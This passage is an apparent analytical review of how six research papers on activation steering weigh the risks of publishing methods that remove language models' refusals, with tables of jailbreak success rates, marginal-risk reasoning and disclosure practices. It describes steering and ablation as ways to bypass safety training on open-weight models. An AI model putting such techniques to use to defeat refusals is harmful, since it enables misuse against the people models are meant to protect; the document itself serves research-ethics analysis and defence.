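| Arditi and colleagues | Yes, as a limitation of their method | Yes, fine-tuning | No, they present a new method | Yes, by informing policy and research |
| Eshraghi and colleagues | Yes | Not stated | Partly, since they say all steering methods share the risk | Partly, since they expect better control of models to do more good than harm |
| Bodin and colleagues | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Partly, since they aim to explain how refusal works |
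| Bas and Novak | Yes, as a warning | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, through testing and monitoring |
| Morise | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly, since steering can help a model resist jailbreaks |
| Raj | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### How much protection the access requirement gives

Eshraghi and colleagues point out that their method needs access to a model's activations and a trained sparse autoencoder. They write that such methods "do not enable new attacks on deployed black-box systems", which is correct for someone who can only send text to a closed model.

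The access requirement protects open-weight models much less. Eshraghi and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, two open-weight models from families with published autoencoders. Customers of steering services also have some of the necessary access.

If a developer adopts a steering method, it can help even attackers who have no access to activations, as Xiong and colleagues found with prompt attacks on steered models. Eshraghi and colleagues recommend inference-time steering for products whose developers can't retrain the model. They tested how well it reduced toxic language and made text more fearful or sad, but they did not test refusals. A developer would need to test refusals before relying on their statement about black-box systems.

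Bas and Novak warn that someone with access to activations doesn't need to retrain a model, because "simple arithmetic operations on the residual stream are sufficient to bypass safety training". This is compatible with the previous claim, despite sounding like its opposite, because the two concern different attackers. The previous claim gives a company that runs a closed model some reassurance about its customers. The warning applies more to the company's staff, intruders and anyone with a downloaded model.

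Bas and Novak conclude that people who deploy open-weight models need to secure both the weights and any interface to the activations. Doing so protects the copy on a company's own servers, but not the copies that other people run.

Their experiments also do not fully support their warning. They scored how strongly the answers showed traits such as deception, but did not test whether steering made a model stop refusing. On average, steering was only slightly better than prompting at producing harmful tendencies, although it raised the score for invented facts by more than 60 points out of 100. Steering also cut the average coherence score to 49.3, from about 88 with prompting, and incoherent answers are less useful to an attacker. The ablation experiments of Arditi and colleagues are better evidence for the warning because they measured refusals directly.

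### Marginal risk

The second premise is a claim about marginal risk, the harm that a method makes possible beyond what its user could already do by other means:

marginal risk = expected harm with the method − expected harm with the best alternative

The result depends heavily on the alternative. Besides the prompts that a program had tailored to each request, Arditi and colleagues compared ablation with jailbreak prompts that people had written by hand. The table shows how far ablation's success rate was above or below each alternative's, with the models' default system prompts:

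| Model | Compared with hand-written prompts | Compared with tailored prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | +50.8 points | −0.3 points |
| Qwen 14B | +52.8 points | +0.8 points |
| Llama 2 7B | +22.5 points | −11.9 points |
| Llama 2 13B | +6.3 points | −21.1 points |

Ablation gives a large advantage to someone who would otherwise copy a jailbreak prompt from the internet, but almost none, or a disadvantage, to someone who can already tailor prompts automatically. Success rates also don't account for effort. A program that tailors prompts has to search for a new one for each request, whereas one ablation works for all requests. A fuller comparison would include the time, money and skill each method requires, and whether the answers were useful to the attacker.

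For open-weight models, the second premise is fairly strong, because someone who can steer a downloaded model can also fine-tune it or download a version without refusals. But people who could use an existing method don't always do so. If 100 people would fine-tune a model to misuse it and a simpler method attracts 30 more, the simpler method adds 30 cases of misuse, even though all 130 people could have used fine-tuning.

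The premise is weaker for an insider at a company with a closed model. The insider could fine-tune the model or steal its weights, but the company may watch for both more closely than for a small change to the software that serves the model. None of the six statements discusses a dishonest employee, and none of the researchers measured how much steering would help one.

The risk from a method also differs from the risk added by publishing another paper about it. Anthropic's researchers steer the company's own models, so some of its employees already know how. They would learn nothing from a paper that repeats the basic technique, even if steering is their easiest way to misuse a model, but they could gain an advantage from a paper on making steering harder to detect.

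### When a new method is stronger

Bodin and colleagues say that their steering directions are simple differences between averages, which are "already known to work". This is true of the formula, but they were trying to find out which examples make it work best. They scored each vector by how often it could change a model's response in either direction:

S = ½ × (share of refused harmful requests that the model now answers) + ½ × (share of answered harmless requests that the model now refuses)

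A vector that changed 90% of the first group and 96% of the second would score 0.93. The researchers counted a change if it occurred at any steering strength they tried, so the score measures how well a vector can work when someone tunes its strength for each request.

The paper's examples came from the published training data of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, and from other public collections. On Tülu, vectors from the training data scored 0.957 on average, compared with 0.891 for vectors from the other collections. On Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't known to have trained on any of the examples, the averages were 0.911 and 0.821. The paper therefore adds something to what was known about choosing examples.

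How much Tülu's training data adds depends on what other data a person already has. The best vector from Tülu's data scored 0.990 on that model, and the best from other data scored 0.977, so someone who had already found that other data would gain only 0.013. Half of the score also comes from making models refuse harmless requests, which doesn't help someone seeking harmful answers.

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, present a new method and include jailbreaking among their tests. Instead of adding the same vector to every activation, their method pushes each one in a direction that depends on its current position. They compared it with an ordinary steering vector on 100 harmful requests, using Llama Guard 3 as the judge:

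| Model | Harmful compliance, ordinary vector | Harmful compliance, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 94% |

The new method did better on two models but not on the third, where the ordinary vector left little room for improvement. With only 100 requests, even the ten-point difference for Gemma is uncertain. Its standard error would be about 5.5 points if the two sets of answers were independent, but the researchers used the same requests for both methods, so comparing the results request by request would be more precise.

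The public method already removed most refusals from these models, which limits what a stronger one could add. But a future model might resist the public method and still comply under the stronger one. In that case, the public method's availability would be no reason to publish the stronger one.

Publishing only the harmless uses of steering would be hard. Abdullaev and colleagues tested their method on jailbreaking, but also on multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and on controlling the style of generated images. They could have left out the jailbreak test, but a reader could still have run it using the published method. Leaving it out would have kept the results from developers and done little to hinder an attacker.

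Improvements unrelated to refusals raise a similar problem. On Llama 3.1 8B, Eshraghi and colleagues kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxic language while steering only about half of the tokens, which also damaged the text less. They acknowledge that someone could reverse the direction to make a model more toxic, but say that all steering methods carry this risk. That is true, but the improvement in fluency is new and might also help someone who steers towards toxicity. The researchers didn't test the reversed direction.

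### Whether the findings help defenders

Researchers suggest several ways their findings could make models safer. Bas and Novak suggest that developers could use them in red-teaming, or attacking their own models to find weaknesses. They also propose "watchdog" classifiers that would read a model's activations and detect when it was becoming deceptive or inventing facts. Bodin and colleagues hope that knowing how training data affects steering will help developers choose better data.

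Bas and Novak proposed a watchdog but didn't build one, and Bodin and colleagues proposed an improved mixture of data but didn't train a model on it. Morise went further and steered Llama 3.1 8B to respond more safely to jailbreak prompts. An automated judge scored his best version 4.86 out of 5 for harmlessness, and scored the other versions and the unsteered model between 4.47 and 4.79. He did not test the method against someone who could steer the model back.

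Publication helps only if someone acts on it. A simple comparison makes this clear. Let B be the harm that defenders would prevent by acting on a finding, p the probability that they act in time, and R the additional harm from people who misuse the publication. Publishing does more good than harm if

p × B > R

As an invented example, suppose a defence would prevent 50 harmful incidents and publication would cause 5. Publishing would be worthwhile if the chance that someone puts the defence into use were above 10%. If publication would cause 20 incidents, that chance would have to be above 40%. None of the six statements includes an estimate of the incidents prevented, the incidents caused or the chance that the defence is used.

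Other researchers do respond, as Li and Kasneci did with their repair for steering vectors. It is less clear that developers have built such work into their products, since the newer open-weight models that Young tested were not consistently harder to alter than older ones.

Attackers can also act sooner than developers. Someone with a downloaded model can try a new method the day it appears, while the developer may need months to train a more resistant model, and the old weights remain available even then. A finding about an open-weight model therefore protects its successors more than the model itself. A company that hosts its model and keeps control of the weights can add a filter or replace the model for everyone.

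Relying on a narrow test can also mislead defenders. Raj looked for steering strengths that changed a behaviour without lowering a model's scores on three standard tests by more than a chosen limit. He then fixed each strength and checked it on new questions. With a limit of 3 percentage points, 40 of 55 settings still changed the behaviour and passed the check on the model's abilities.

On school mathematics, which was not one of the three tests, the same settings lowered accuracy by 10.24 points on average. The drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases, because each case used 64 questions. Raj also had an automated judge score written answers from 0 to 4 for refusal. The unsteered models averaged 2.62, and steering meant to increase refusal lowered the average slightly, to 2.51. A company that used such steering as a safeguard because of its multiple-choice results might get no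 protection from it.

In his ethics statement, Raj similarly warns against confusing control over a model with alignment, and says that passing his tests doesn't guarantee that a steered model is safe to deploy. This warning gives defenders no new defence, but they can use it to decide what to check first.

### What researchers release and withhold

Deciding to publish still leaves open how much to include. The choices vary widely, even among papers on similar methods:

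| Source | Harmful examples | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Print sample answers | Release their code |
| Eshraghi and colleagues | Print toxic samples with warnings, but leave out slurs against particular groups | None stated |
| Bodin and colleagues | Print only the first sentence of harmful answers | None stated |
| Morise | Removes potentially harmful parts | Recommends safeguards that check a model's output |
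| Bas and Novak | No policy stated | Recommend securing weights and access to activations |
| Raj | No policy stated | Recommends broader tests and monitoring before deployment |

Withholding harmful answers prevents a paper from spreading dangerous or offensive text. It does little to prevent misuse of the method, because anyone who can reproduce the attack can generate new answers. It also makes the results harder to check. If a paper prints only the first sentence of an answer, readers can see that the model didn't refuse, but they can't tell whether the rest was accurate, useful or even coherent. Researchers could address this by giving reviewers and other trusted researchers the full answers on request.

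Releasing code has greater benefits and risks than publishing only a written description, because it lets other scientists reproduce an experiment exactly but also lets people run an attack without understanding it. Publishing the method has helped later research. For example, Abdullaev and colleagues followed the experimental setup of Arditi and colleagues and compared their own method with ordinary steering, which showed that the improvement was small on some models. A written description might have been enough for this, since the basic calculation is short.

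Eshraghi and colleagues give the clearest reason for withholding material. They left out examples with slurs because printing them would add too little scientific value to justify the harm. Researchers could apply the same test to each part of a paper, including the code, the finished vectors and the settings that worked best. To judge a risk, a reader may need the success rate but not a ready-to-use vector.

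Measuring the risks would make such decisions easier, and Bodin and colleagues do so for a different risk. Their method includes a technique for guessing whether a model saw a particular example in training, which someone might misuse to uncover private data. On examples that were otherwise alike, the technique achieved an AUROC of only 0.516–0.540, barely better than guessing. Their ethics statement therefore describes this risk as low for the models they tested, and readers can check the figures. They don't estimate how much their steering vectors would help an attacker.

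None of the six statements mentions telling a model's developer about the findings before publication. In software security, researchers often report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it. The same practice would suit a steering service, whose operator could remove a feature or add a filter before an attack became public. Goodfire, for example, could have blocked the "brand identity" feature for all its customers at once.

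Privately notifying a developer of an attack before publishing it is less useful when people have already downloaded the open-weight model. The developer could still use the time before publication to test its next model against the attack. Notice would be most valuable before a model's first release, when the developer can still change the weights or decide not to publish them.
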